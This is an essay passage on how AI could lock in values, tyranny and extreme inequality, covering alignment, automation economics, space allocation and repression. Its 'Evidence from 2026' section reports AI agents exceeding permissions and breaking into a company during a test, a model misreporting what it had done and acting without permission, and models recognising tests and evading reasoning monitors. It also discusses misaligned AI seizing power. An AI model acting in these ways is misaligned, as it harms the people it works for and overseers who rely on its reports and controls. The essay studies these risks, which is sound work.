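People already try to bind their future selves, by taking vows or by avoiding books and friends that might change their minds. These methods often fail, but MacAskill expects much stronger ones, most obviously for digital minds, whose weights engineers could edit directly, and eventually for human brains. A religious zealot could make himself unable to doubt his faith. A party member could prove his devotion by making it irrevocable. Ordinary people might face pressure to make themselves permanently abhor opinions their community condemned. Some preferences would be self-preserving. For example, a believer could choose to want to obey his religious teacher and to want to keep that preference.

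A ruler could rely on allies who had permanently fixed their own loyalty. They would not want to break their promises, so he wouldn't need a court to enforce them.

The ruler has less reason to fix his own aims, because he would give up the freedom to change his mind. Someone who has taken great risks to gain power over everybody else may not want to lose control of his own future. The ruler most likely to do it is a true believer who fears that he or his successors will become less committed.

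A dictator who made his own preferences permanent would need to choose the right ones the first time, because he would no longer want to correct a mistake. Beliefs also depend on one another, so if he couldn't give up one false belief, he might need many more to defend it. For example, if he couldn't doubt his farming policy, he would have to blame every famine on something else.

### If alignment fails

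Most of these methods require someone to give a mind chosen goals and be sure it has them. For AI systems this is the alignment problem, which nobody has solved. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a solution, and the main objection to it is that solving alignment may be the hardest part.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a dominant institution would need to solve only a relatively simple version of the problem. AI of about human ability would be enough, so nobody would have to control a machine far cleverer than themselves. Without competitors, the institution could use slow and expensive methods and ban any that were less safe. The result wouldn't have to be perfect, either. Rather than rely on a long line of human heirs, a ruler might prefer a system that shared most of his values and never had to hand over power again.

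They also argue that if people keep building more numerous and more capable AI systems without learning to align them, misaligned AI is more likely to end up ruling the world than to leave human politics as it was.

A misaligned AI taking power would be a different catastrophe from permanent human tyranny. It might not aim to keep people poor or without rights, and might kill or ignore them instead. Its rule might not be permanent either. If it came to power because nobody knew how to give AI systems lasting goals, it might face the same problem when it built its successors.

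Their reply also contains little about a middle case, in which AI remains useful but unreliable for a long time. A ruler who knew this would keep people in charge of his weapons, and those people could still refuse an order. How long this lasted would depend on how quickly AI became reliable and how patient rulers were.

### Evidence from 2026

The most recent evidence on whether developers can reliably set an AI's goals comes largely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. In July 2026, hundreds of the company's AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face when they were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards of its public version, did so 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing to customers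 in September, never did.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported on 28 September that OpenAI was abandoning the model's release, which it had planned for October. In an interview in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

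Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from lazily giving up on hard tasks. This trade-off would be especially awkward for an AGI that enforced a constitution. An ordinary AI assistant can stop and ask its user, but the AGI's founders might have been dead for centuries. It could consult the stored original or act on its own judgement.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI planned to look for the cause, build later versions on the same underlying model, and train them further by rewarding the right behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Cutting off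 access limits the harm a model can do during training but doesn't change its aims. A system that ran a world government couldn't work under that kind of restriction.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report on the new model. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI had already found that GPT-6 Astra could evade such monitors, mostly when testers told it to, but judged it less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

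These results concern differences between models, whereas value drift happens to a single system over time. The weights of GPT-6 Astra don't change in storage, so a ruler who liked that version could keep it. But he couldn't rely on tests like these to show that it was safe enough. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without a mistake. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate was below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials and no failures. The trials would also have to be realistic enough that the system behaved as it would in real situations, which is hard to arrange if it can recognise a test.

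OpenAI was working quickly and against competitors. A secure world government could spend a century on one model, so it would have a better chance of success. But a ruler has to trust his machines from the day he dismisses his soldiers, which he may do sooner. In a report quoted by Engadget, OpenAI said it didn't believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding responsibly at full speed for much longer.

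### Whether reflection would make values converge

An order that could keep its aims might still give them up if careful thought led it to better ones. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that institutions which took philosophy seriously might come to behave very similarly, even if they started with very different values. This might happen if some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, as moral realism holds, and if careful thinkers tend to discover them.

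A theory called Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds offers another possible reason to compromise between different values. If the universe is big enough, it may contain many distant agents who reason alike but value different things. An agent who decides to compromise then has evidence that the others are compromising too, even though they can never communicate. On this theory, each of them has a reason to promote a mixture of everyone's values.

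Most large societies once allowed slavery, and governments everywhere have since abolished it. But they didn't converge on this view independently. Britain, for instance, used its navy and treaties to press other countries into giving up the slave trade. MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition might easily not have happened.

Even if reflection leads everyone to the same moral beliefs, a ruler might conclude that his rule was unjust and continue it anyway. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely judge an act wrong and feel no motive to avoid it. Even those who think this is impossible usually accept that the motive may be weak, and a dictator would have a great deal to lose by acting on it.

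The ruler would also have to be willing to reflect. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that if values do converge, only institutions that refused to pursue certain philosophical questions could keep different values. A cynical ruler who suspected that reflection would lead him to free his subjects would have good reason to refuse. A sincere believer would be more likely to expect reflection to prove him right, so he might allow it and change his mind, unless he had already made himself unable to doubt.

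## How inequality and poverty could become permanent

An unequal distribution of wealth can last a very long time without any ruler intending it to, as long as nothing disrupts it. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that only four things have reduced inequality on a large scale: wars that mobilise whole populations, revolutions that transform a society, state collapse, and deadly epidemics.

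### What has reduced inequality

Stanford FSI's *Stanford historian uncovers a grim correlation between violence and inequality* gives Scheidel's account of how these disasters reduce inequality. The bubonic plague of the fourteenth century killed about a third of the population but left fields, buildings and tools standing. Labour became scarce, so wages rose and the gap between rich and poor narrowed. The Second World War reduced inequality through huge tax increases and government intervention in the economy. When a state collapses, everybody is worse off, but the rich lose most because the state had protected their wealth. These effects wore off, and inequality returned once the plague subsided and the population began to grow again.

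In *Stability vs. Equality?*, Niepelt quotes Scheidel as writing that for thousands of years "stability favored economic inequality". A singleton could be the most stable order ever, because it would have no foreign enemies and, by definition, could put down revolutions. Epidemics might still happen, but the plague raised wages only because landowners needed the surviving workers. If machines did the work, an epidemic could kill a third of humanity without making labour scarce.

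Scheidel may exaggerate the need for violence. Hoyer (2018), in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account*, points out that inequality fell sharply in Portugal during the Second World War, although the country largely escaped the fighting. It also fell in several Latin American countries in the 1950s and 1960s without a recent shock of the kind Scheidel describes. Scheidel dismisses the Latin American cases as short-lived and mentions Portugal without explaining it. Hoyer suggests that several peaceful reforms, kept up together for a long time, might achieve what no single reform has. A world government could carry out such reforms, but nobody outside it could force it to.

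In nineteenth-century Europe, the threat of violence may have been enough to reduce inequality. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) cites changes in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. In England and Wales, it rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. Meanwhile, Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927. A growing number of skilled workers also helped to reduce inequality.

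Acemoglu and Robinson argue that an elite that fears revolution gives the poor votes, rather than just money, because the poor wouldn't believe a promise of future payments. The elite would stop paying once the danger had passed.

Their model is easier to follow with some invented numbers. Suppose that a country of 100 people has a total income of 1,000 a year. Ninety poor people get 4 each, and ten rich people get 64 each. A revolution would destroy two-fifths of the economy, but the poor would share the remaining 600, or about 6.7 each, every year from then on. The elite can tax all incomes at two-thirds and share out the proceeds equally, which raises each poor person's income to 8. (At any higher rate, people would hide their income.) If it does this only in years when revolution threatens, and those are a fraction q of all years, a poor person who is patient enough to care about the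 long-run average can expect

4 + 4q.

This is more than 6.7 only if q is greater than two-thirds. If the threat is rarer than that, the elite has to extend the vote, so that the poor majority can set the tax itself and get 8 every year. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany got a welfare state before it got full democracy, since it had the best-organised socialist party of the time and the threat was frequent enough to make the payments credible.

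If there is never a threat of revolution, q is zero, and the elite neither pays the poor nor shares power, so the poor get 4 a year forever. A ruler with fully automated policing would be in this position.

Revolutions abroad can also make the threat of revolution at home credible. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* recounts that the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. A world state would have no neighbours, so no revolution abroad could frighten its rulers into reform.

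The vote may also have spread because the elite's values changed, its factions wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these contributed, especially to votes for women, but they consider the threat of revolution the major factor in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. If changing values mattered more than they think, a secure elite might still choose to share.

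### Families that outlast upheaval

Even a revolution that destroys fortunes may not permanently change which families are better off. Around 1950, China's new Communist government took more than 40 per cent of the country's farmland from its owners and gave it to poorer peasants. In *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), Alberto Alesina and four co-authors used archival, census and household survey data to study the old elite's descendants. The revolution largely removed the elite's advantage at first, but people whose grandparents belonged to the elite now earn about 16 per cent more than others and have spent about 11 per cent longer in education. The researchers found evidence that these families had passed on skills and values, and that their kinship networks had survived.

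Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti matched surnames in Florence's tax census of 1427 with the city's tax records for 2011. People whose surnames were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5 per cent more in 2011, on average, than people whose surnames were at the 10th percentile. The gap in wealth was more than 10 per cent. Because they couldn't trace family trees, Barone and Mocetti treated everyone with the same surname as one family, which probably makes these estimates less precise.

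It is surprising that any gap remains, because if half of an advantage passes from each generation to the next, only about a millionth of it should be left after twenty generations. But at 5 per cent the gap is very small, and the rich families of 1427 had lost nearly all of their lead. Florence therefore shows that advantages can last for centuries, but not that great inequality can.

Both studies also concern economies in which people can earn a living by working. The grandchildren of Chinese landlords recovered without their families' land because their education and connections helped them earn more. If labour had been worthless, recovering would have been much harder.

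### When machines can do the work

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that, without strong redistribution, wealth tends to become ever more concentrated, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, new capital made workers more valuable. If there are more hammers than hands to use them, the price of hammers falls and wages rise. This check on inequality would stop working if robots could use the hammers.

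Economists measure how easily capital replaces labour by the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which firms increase their capital per worker when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of capital. In a standard model where σ is constant,

capital income ÷ labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ),

where K/L is capital per worker and c is a constant. Suppose that the owners of capital start with a third of all income, and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold. If σ is 0.5, their share falls to about half a per cent, because there aren't enough workers to make use of the machines. If σ is 2, it rises to 83 per cent.

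Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent, partly because new technology kept making each worker more productive. Trammell and Patel expect AI and robotics to push σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, well above 1. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) argues that even before full automation, automation increases inequality by raising the incomes of people who own capital.

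Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. When σ is 2 in the example above, labour's share falls from 67 to 17 per cent, but total income grows sixteenfold, so wages quadruple. But if a machine can do everything a worker does for $2 a day, no employer will pay the worker more than that. People without capital would then lose their bargaining power as well as their living, because their employers would lose nothing from a strike.

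Poor countries would be in a similar position. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported equipment and methods made their underused workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end when labour no longer matters. Each country's relative income per person would then roughly reflect the capital it started with. Countries with oil or minerals might do better, but natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own much of the resources in poor countries.

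### Frozen shares and growing ones

After full automation, each person's share of the world's wealth would stay the same forever if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same share of their income, earned the same return and suffered no unexpected losses. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at about 0.95. The highest they know of for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

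The figure is so high because few people own the capital that automation makes more productive. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is about 0.75 for wealth as a whole but well over 0.9 for shares in public companies, and 42 per cent of Americans own no shares at all. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which do not help build robots.

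The shares would change if some people earned higher returns than others. If one fortune grows by 5 per cent a year and another by 4 per cent, the ratio of the first to the second rises 2.6-fold in 100 years and about 120-fold in 500. The table shows what happens if a group that owns 1 per cent of the world's wealth earns 5 per cent a year while everyone else earns 4.

| Years | Increase in the ratio | Group's share of world wealth |
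|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1% |
| 100 | 2.6-fold | 2.6% |
| 300 | 18-fold | 15% |
| 500 | 120-fold | 55% |
| 1,000 | 14,000-fold | 99% |

Trammell and Patel give reasons to expect such a gap. Large investors can pay for better advice, and many fast-growing companies sell shares only to them. Privately held firms owned 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and own 19 per cent now.

Attitudes to risk would matter too. Suppose investors can repeatedly make an even-money bet that they have a 60 per cent chance of winning. In the long run, an investor who stakes a fifth of her wealth each time will see it grow by about 2 per cent a round, one who stakes three-fifths will lose about 8 per cent a round, and one who never bets will neither gain nor lose. The Kelly rule gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest, which here is a fifth. Trammell and Patel say that if investors have the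 same opportunities and save equally, those who follow something close to this rule will end up with almost all the wealth.

No family has kept up a 5 per cent return for 500 years, because wars and confiscations destroy fortunes, heirs spend them, and new entrepreneurs overtake the old rich. A singleton might end the wars, and existing investors' AI systems could start the new companies. Heirs could still waste their money, but Trammell and Patel expect the rich to use trusts more often to stop descendants from spending it quickly. A family that did lose its capital would probably never recover, because its members couldn't earn any of it back by working.

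### Whether owners of capital would take everything

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, thinks labour's share of income is unlikely to fall to zero. That would require machines to be perfect substitutes for people in every job, or capital to grow without limit. Capital would keep growing only if the return on each additional machine stayed above depreciation plus the return savers demand, however many machines already existed. Rapid progress raises this threshold because it makes machines obsolete sooner. If machines lose 30 per cent of their value each year and savers want 3 per cent, each new machine must produce at least 33 per cent of its cost every year. Albrecht thinks capital's share might stop at 70 or 80 per cent.

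He may be right, though part of that loss happens because better machines have become cheaper, which makes it easier to build more. Inequality could still be far higher than any on record. If 80 per cent of income came from capital, capital incomes had a Gini coefficient of 0.9 and everyone earned the same wage, the coefficient for total income would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Albrecht's criticism of Trammell and Patel's remedy, a progressive global tax on capital, is more damaging. Albrecht argues that people who get less for their savings will save less, so there will be fewer machines and workers will produce and earn less. Worldwide coordination could stop the rich from moving their capital elsewhere, but it couldn't make them save. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth, probably more than it would today, but think slower growth is worth accepting if one wants to limit inequality.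 The harm to wages would be a serious objection during the transition, but much less so once people earned very little from work.

The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, doubts that today's owners would keep their property. If AI systems make all the investment decisions and can own things, he expects them to end up with the capital. He also sees no reason why anyone powerful enough to ignore human property law would respect it. Under a singleton, a fortune would last only as long as the ruler chose to protect it, just as English chantries kept their endowments only until the Crown seized them under a 1547 act. The permanent distribution might therefore be simpler than the one Trammell and Patel describe, with the ruler owning everything and other people having only what he let them keep.

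Extreme wealth could also lead to political power. In Mint, the economist Kaushik Basu warns that a handful of extremely rich people could use AI to set up a global authoritarian state. He wants a special tax on their wealth to make this harder, with the proceeds going to people on low incomes.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They think redistribution would be politically easier when nobody needed a reward for working hard, and that people might keep some power because they could still cause destruction, even if production no longer depended on them. One reader objects that biological weapons endanger human beings much more than they endanger a state run by machines. A government that feared violence from its citizens might also prefer to have fewer of them.

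### First claims on space

Nearly all the resources that people might ever own are beyond Earth. MacAskill argues in his essay for Forethought that how people first divide them could determine the distribution of wealth indefinitely. His argument depends on defence-dominance, meaning that holding territory or resources is much easier than seizing them. If star systems are easy to defend, their first owners can keep them for as long as they like.

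That first division could come soon after the development of very advanced AI. MacAskill says that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and the galaxies beyond. The craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build industry on arrival. He considers three ways of deciding who gets what.

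Under first possession, star systems go to whoever reaches them first, so a lead of a few years in rocketry could become a permanent lead in wealth. The rule would also encourage waste. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which Bostrom cites, competing colonists use up much of what they are competing for unless a singleton restrains them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming sovereignty over celestial bodies, but it has no means of stopping a state that ignores it.

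An auction would avoid the race, but the richest people at the time could buy the most. Governments could share the proceeds equally, which would help poorer people a great deal in the short run. But it might do little for their descendants, because the buyers would own the stars forever and the families who received the money might spend it.

Planned allocation could give everyone an equal share of the stars. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion, or more than twelve for each person now alive. But someone struggling to buy food might sell their share for very little, so the plan might have to allow leases and ban sales. The planners would also have to decide what to give people who weren't born yet, and whether to count digital minds as people. MacAskill warns that even a principled procedure could turn out badly if its principles were wrong.

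A singleton could allocate territory, but defence-dominance would make it difficult to correct a bad division later. Once independent owners could defend their star systems against it, it would no longer be a singleton. To keep the power to redistribute, it would need its own forces in every system from the beginning. Collecting taxes would also be slow, since a demand sent to the Andromeda galaxy would take about 2.5 million years to arrive. Space settlement could therefore make inequality permanent even if no single power ruled everyone.

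Nobody knows whether star systems would be easy to defend. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. He thinks advanced technology could make the defenders' advantage last, since there would eventually be no new weapons left to invent. Attackers might instead hold the lasting advantage, because defenders would have very little warning of a projectile travelling at nearly the speed of light.

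### Poverty without scarcity

In the compounding example, the slower group's wealth still grows about fiftyfold in the first century, so its members don't get poorer even as they fall further behind. Inequality and poverty can each exist without the other, because inequality is a difference in how much people have, while poverty here means having too little to live on.

Since 2025, the World Bank has counted people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day. It adjusts this figure for differences in prices between countries. Giving $3 a day to all 8 billion people would cost

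$3 × 365 × 8 billion ≈ $8.8 trillion a year.

World output, adjusted for prices in the same way, is roughly $175 trillion, so this would take about 5 per cent of it. If output grew a hundredfold and the population stayed the same, the share would fall to 0.05 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, that growth would take about 156 years. Helping only the 800 million or so people below the line would cost much less, even if they had no income.

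| Payment | Cost per year | Share of output now | Share after hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 a day to people below the line | $0.9 trillion | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| $3 a day to everyone | $8.8 trillion | 5% | 0.05% |
| $50 a day to everyone | $146 trillion | 83% | 0.8% |

A very poor world state could still have poverty because it didn't have enough for everyone, and it might stay poor if it chose to stagnate. If population grew as fast as output, the shares in the table would never fall. But in a singleton a hundred times richer than today's world, with a similar population, lasting poverty would have to come from exclusion or indifference, because ending it would cost the ruler almost nothing.

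Indifference from the rich might not be enough by itself to make other people poorer. People whose labour the rich no longer wanted could still grow food and build houses for one another, as long as they had land and were free to trade. They would be about as well off as before automation. They would become poorer if the owners of the machines took the land or outbid them for it. In the Scottish Highlands, from the late eighteenth century, landlords evicted thousands of tenant farmers because sheep were more profitable. Owners of solar farms and robot factories might have the same reason to remove people. A fixed cash payment might not protect people either, if competition for land made food much more expensive.

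Plentiful food doesn't help people who have no way to get it. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed perhaps three million people, although the economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal had more food that year than in 1941, when there was no famine. Food prices had risen far beyond what rural labourers could afford. Some historians think the shortage was worse than Sen believed, but most agree that the colonial government could have saved many more lives. A world government that controlled all land and payments could cut people off from food much more thoroughly, and they would have no other country to flee to.

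Zvi argues that inequality wouldn't be a problem in itself if everyone had plenty. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. But he agrees that people are often right to fear inequality, because wealth turns into power. Someone who lives comfortably on a ruler's payments can become destitute as soon as the ruler stops paying. Permanent inequality of this kind would leave everyone but the ruler always at risk of poverty.

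### Bostrom's case for sharing early

Bostrom suggests that a singleton set up before anyone has a decisive technological lead could share resources more fairly. An agreement to share is easiest to reach early, when nobody knows who will win. Suppose that ten countries are equally likely to end up with everything. Each would be better off with a guaranteed tenth than with a one-in-ten chance of the whole, because the first trillion dollars does a country much more good than the hundredth. But the agreement becomes harder to reach as one country pulls ahead. If the value of a share is proportional to its square root, a country whose chance of winning everything is p will refuse any guaranteed share smaller than p². A country with a 10 per cent chance would accept as little as 1 per cent of the total, but it would demand at least 36 per cent if its chance rose to 60 per cent, and at least 81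 per cent if its chance rose to 90 per cent.

An early singleton would also be unusually well placed to carry out the agreement. Trammell and Patel worry that capital would flee from any country that taxed it heavily. An investor who sends all new investment abroad will have twice as much capital there as at home after about a decade if returns are 5 per cent, and within a year if they are 100 per cent. If a singleton controlled taxation everywhere, investors could not avoid a tax by moving their capital. The singleton could also keep the stars in common ownership and lease them out, so that people born later would get a share.

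But the singleton might not keep its side of the agreement. Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation for the spread of the vote assumes that the elite can't take the vote back, because people are hard to exclude once they have it and have formed parties. Automated forces could make excluding them much easier. Trammell and Patel would rather spread the ownership of capital than rely on regular payments, so that ordinary people keep some real power. But a ruler who can cancel payments can also confiscate property. Poorer members of the union would be safe only if they also had some control over the forces that protected their share.

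## Whether a secure ruler would go on violating rights

A ruler who can cancel every payment and seize every house may choose not to. For oppression to last, something must lead him to keep violating rights after he is safe. He might enjoy hurting people or believe he ought to. He might not care about them and harm them whenever it is convenient. Or he might sincerely but wrongly think he is treating everyone properly. Security removes fear, which is a common reason for abuse, but it doesn't remove these other causes.

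### Repression and threat

Governments mostly repress people who oppose them. *State Repression and Political Order* (Davenport 2007) reviewed some forty years of statistical research and reported that every study of the subject had found more coercion where people challenged the authorities, a pattern Davenport calls the Law of Coercive Responsiveness. The pattern appeared across different countries, periods and measures of repression, and few findings in political science have held up so well. If rulers jail and torture people mainly to stop challenges, a ruler whom nobody could challenge would have much less reason to do either.

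But these studies mostly count acts, such as arrests, bans and killings, and governments have less need for these when people have given up resisting. Some of the researchers Davenport reviews find that full autocracies use less coercion than partly democratic regimes, a pattern known as "more murder in the middle". A full autocracy may keep opposition parties illegal for decades without arresting anyone for starting one, but the law still violates everyone's rights.

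Rulers also respond to ideas. By most accounts the American communist party did little that was threatening between the 1930s and the 1960s, yet the government repressed it severely. Davenport attributes this to the communists' desire to replace the whole political and economic system. The conference paper *Repression, Group Threat, and the Threat Environment* adds that how threatening a group seems depends on the other groups around it, so the same movement can be a major threat in one country and a minor annoyance in another. If so, a ruler who has defeated all armed rebels may start to see peaceful critics as a threat.

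Repression can also continue after the danger has passed. Davenport treats this as an open question, and Davenport and Loyle, in *The States Must Be Crazy*, ask why authorities keep repressing when the effect on dissent is so unpredictable. One possible reason is belief. A crusade broke the power of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, by 1229, but inquisitors hunted them for another century because the Church objected to their doctrine as well as to the lords who had protected them.

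Davenport's other main finding is that democracy reduces repression, but perhaps only in countries that are already very democratic. Of democracy's features, limits on what the head of government can do seem to help most. A secure ruler would face no threats, which should reduce repression, but also no limits, which should increase it, and nobody has data on a ruler in that position.

### The ruler as rancher

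The economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interest gives rulers a reason to treat their subjects fairly well. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) describes Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord whose subjects apparently preferred his heavy, regular taxes to raids by bandits who soon moved on. A "roving bandit" takes everything he can carry, but a "stationary bandit" who expects to tax the same people next year wants them alive and productive. He therefore forbids others to rob or maim them and leaves them enough to make work worthwhile. Olson compares him to a rancher who makes sure his cattle have water.

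Suppose the ruler gets a third of whatever his subjects produce. He will spend a dollar on irrigation or policing if it raises their output by more than three dollars. The subjects would be better off if he spent more. He also sets taxes at the level that brings in the most money, which leaves them much poorer than they could be. But they are still far better off than they would be under roving bandits.

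This restraint depends on how long the ruler expects to last. A ruler who might lose power within a year gains by confiscating any farm worth more than a year's tax on it. Olson thinks this is why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life. By the same reasoning, an ageless ruler with no rivals would be a better autocrat than any before, because none of them could have expected to rule for as long.

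The economist Tyler Cowen objects in *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that much of Olson's argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. Olson acknowledges that autocrats spend heavily on armies and prestige, but a ruler who starves millions of his own subjects for the sake of a theory isn't behaving as Olson's model predicts.

A more basic problem is that a ruler who no longer lives off his subjects' work has less reason to treat them well. Suppose that a network of clinics costs $100 million and raises people's output by $400 million. If the ruler takes a third of that, he collects $133 million, so he builds the clinics. If machines produce nearly everything and healthier people add only $30 million, he collects $10 million and doesn't build them. Abuse also costs him less. Jailing a worker who pays $5,000 a year in tax loses him that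 revenue, while jailing someone who produces nothing costs him only the cell. He may even prefer to clear people off their land and use it himself.

Oil states provide a partial test. *A political economy of human rights* (2013), by Jacqueline DeMeritt and Joseph Young, compares 141 countries between 1977 and 1999. Governments in countries that earned more than a third of their export revenue from fuel were more likely to kill, torture, imprison or "disappear" their citizens, even after the researchers allowed for democracy, income and violent dissent. DeMeritt and Young argue that repression reduces tax revenue, which matters less to a government with oil to sell. They found less consistent evidence that leaders at greater risk of losing office repressed more, since they could distinguish that effect from zero in only two of six versions of the analysis.

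In The Intelligence Curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to face the same incentives as oil producers, on a larger scale. Norway is the obvious counterexample among oil producers, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, so its government already had to answer to voters.

A ruler who did not need people would not necessarily want to hurt them, but an indifferent ruler would still harm them whenever they were in the way. The Soviet armed forces, for example, set off 456 nuclear explosions on the Kazakh steppe between 1949 and 1989, with villages close by. The officials in charge wanted bombs and had no wish to give the villagers cancer, but protecting them properly would have been inconvenient.

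However, the ruler wouldn't have to care much about other people to treat them better. Ending extreme poverty would cost the ruler of a much richer world almost nothing, so he might pay for it even if he had only a faint preference for other people's welfare. The difference between caring slightly and not caring at all could matter more to his subjects than the difference between caring slightly and caring a lot.

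### Who becomes a dictator

MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that a global dictator would be more likely than other people to be sadistic, narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian (manipulative and cynical), traits that psychologists call the "dark tetrad". He thinks such a ruler might torture his enemies for entertainment. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* claims that dictators with such traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. *What is malevolence?* defines malevolence to include even people who simply don't value others' well-being, and argues that malevolent people are common enough, and likely enough to gain and keep power, to affect the long-term future.

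The claim is plausible, because ruthless people seek power and have fewer scruples about how they get it, but the direct evidence is poor. Dictators don't sit personality tests, so psychologists ask other people about them. Frederick Coolidge and Daniel Segal, for example, used ratings from eleven Iraqis who had known Saddam Hussein, but from only one South Korean academic for Kim Jong-il. Raters already know what a famous tyrant did, and will tend to call him sadistic because of it. Few studies compare dictators with the rivals they defeated, who may have been just as bad. Decades of flattery and fear of assassination could also make a fairly ordinary man paranoid and cruel, so the traits he shows in old age may be a result of his power rather than its cause.

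Even if MacAskill is right that dictators are likelier than other people to be malevolent, most dictators may not be. Suppose that one person in a hundred is seriously malevolent, and that such people are ten times as likely as others to become dictators. Then about 9 per cent of dictators are malevolent. Among ten such rulers in succession, the chance that at least one is malevolent is 62 per cent, but that ruler will eventually die and his subjects will outlast him. A single ruler who never dies has only a 9 per cent chance of being malevolent, but if he is, his subjects will never outlast him. These figures are invented, and the true ones could be much worse.

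Leopold II's career suggests that a ruler's situation can matter as much as his character. As king of the Belgians, he reigned under a constitution while parliament restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote. In the same years he owned the Congo Free State, where his agents took hostages and mutilated people to force villages to deliver rubber. In the discussion of *What is malevolence?* on LessWrong, one contributor accepts that imbalances of power made colonial exploitation possible whoever was in charge, but argues that individual rulers' temperaments greatly affected how many people suffered and died. Both could be true of Leopold. Belgians were safe from him because he couldn't do as he liked in Belgium, and a kinder man with the same power over the Congo might have stopped the mutilations.

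### Wrongs that nobody in power recognises

A kind, well-meaning ruler could still preside over a moral catastrophe, which the philosopher Evan Williams defines as serious wrongdoing that affects vast numbers and involves many members of society. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), he argues that one is probably under way in liberal Western societies.

Part of his argument is that nearly every earlier society did things we now consider monstrous, and many of the people responsible thought well of themselves. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. It would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to get everything right.

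Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can resist this argument. If values drifted at random, every past society would still look wicked by present standards, even though nobody had made moral progress or mistakes. Williams says he is writing for people who believe in objective moral truth.

His other argument is that there are so many ways to go wrong. People might be mistaken about whether animals matter, how harshly to punish criminals, or what they owe to the foreign poor. If pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as humans, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year in the United States is as bad as killing a million people. Suppose that we are 95 per cent sure of being right on each of fifteen independent questions like this. The chance that we are right on all fifteen is

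0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46.

The result depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If they all came from one underlying mistake, so that a society made either all of them or none, the chance of having avoided them would be 95 per cent. If each error excluded the others, it would be only 25 per cent. Some do exclude each other, since a society can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently.

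A world order would also fail to recognize some of its own wrongs, and its subjects would have no other society to compare it with. In 1979 Sweden became the first country to ban all corporal punishment of children. Parents elsewhere could see that Swedish children had not become unruly, and more than sixty countries have since passed similar bans.

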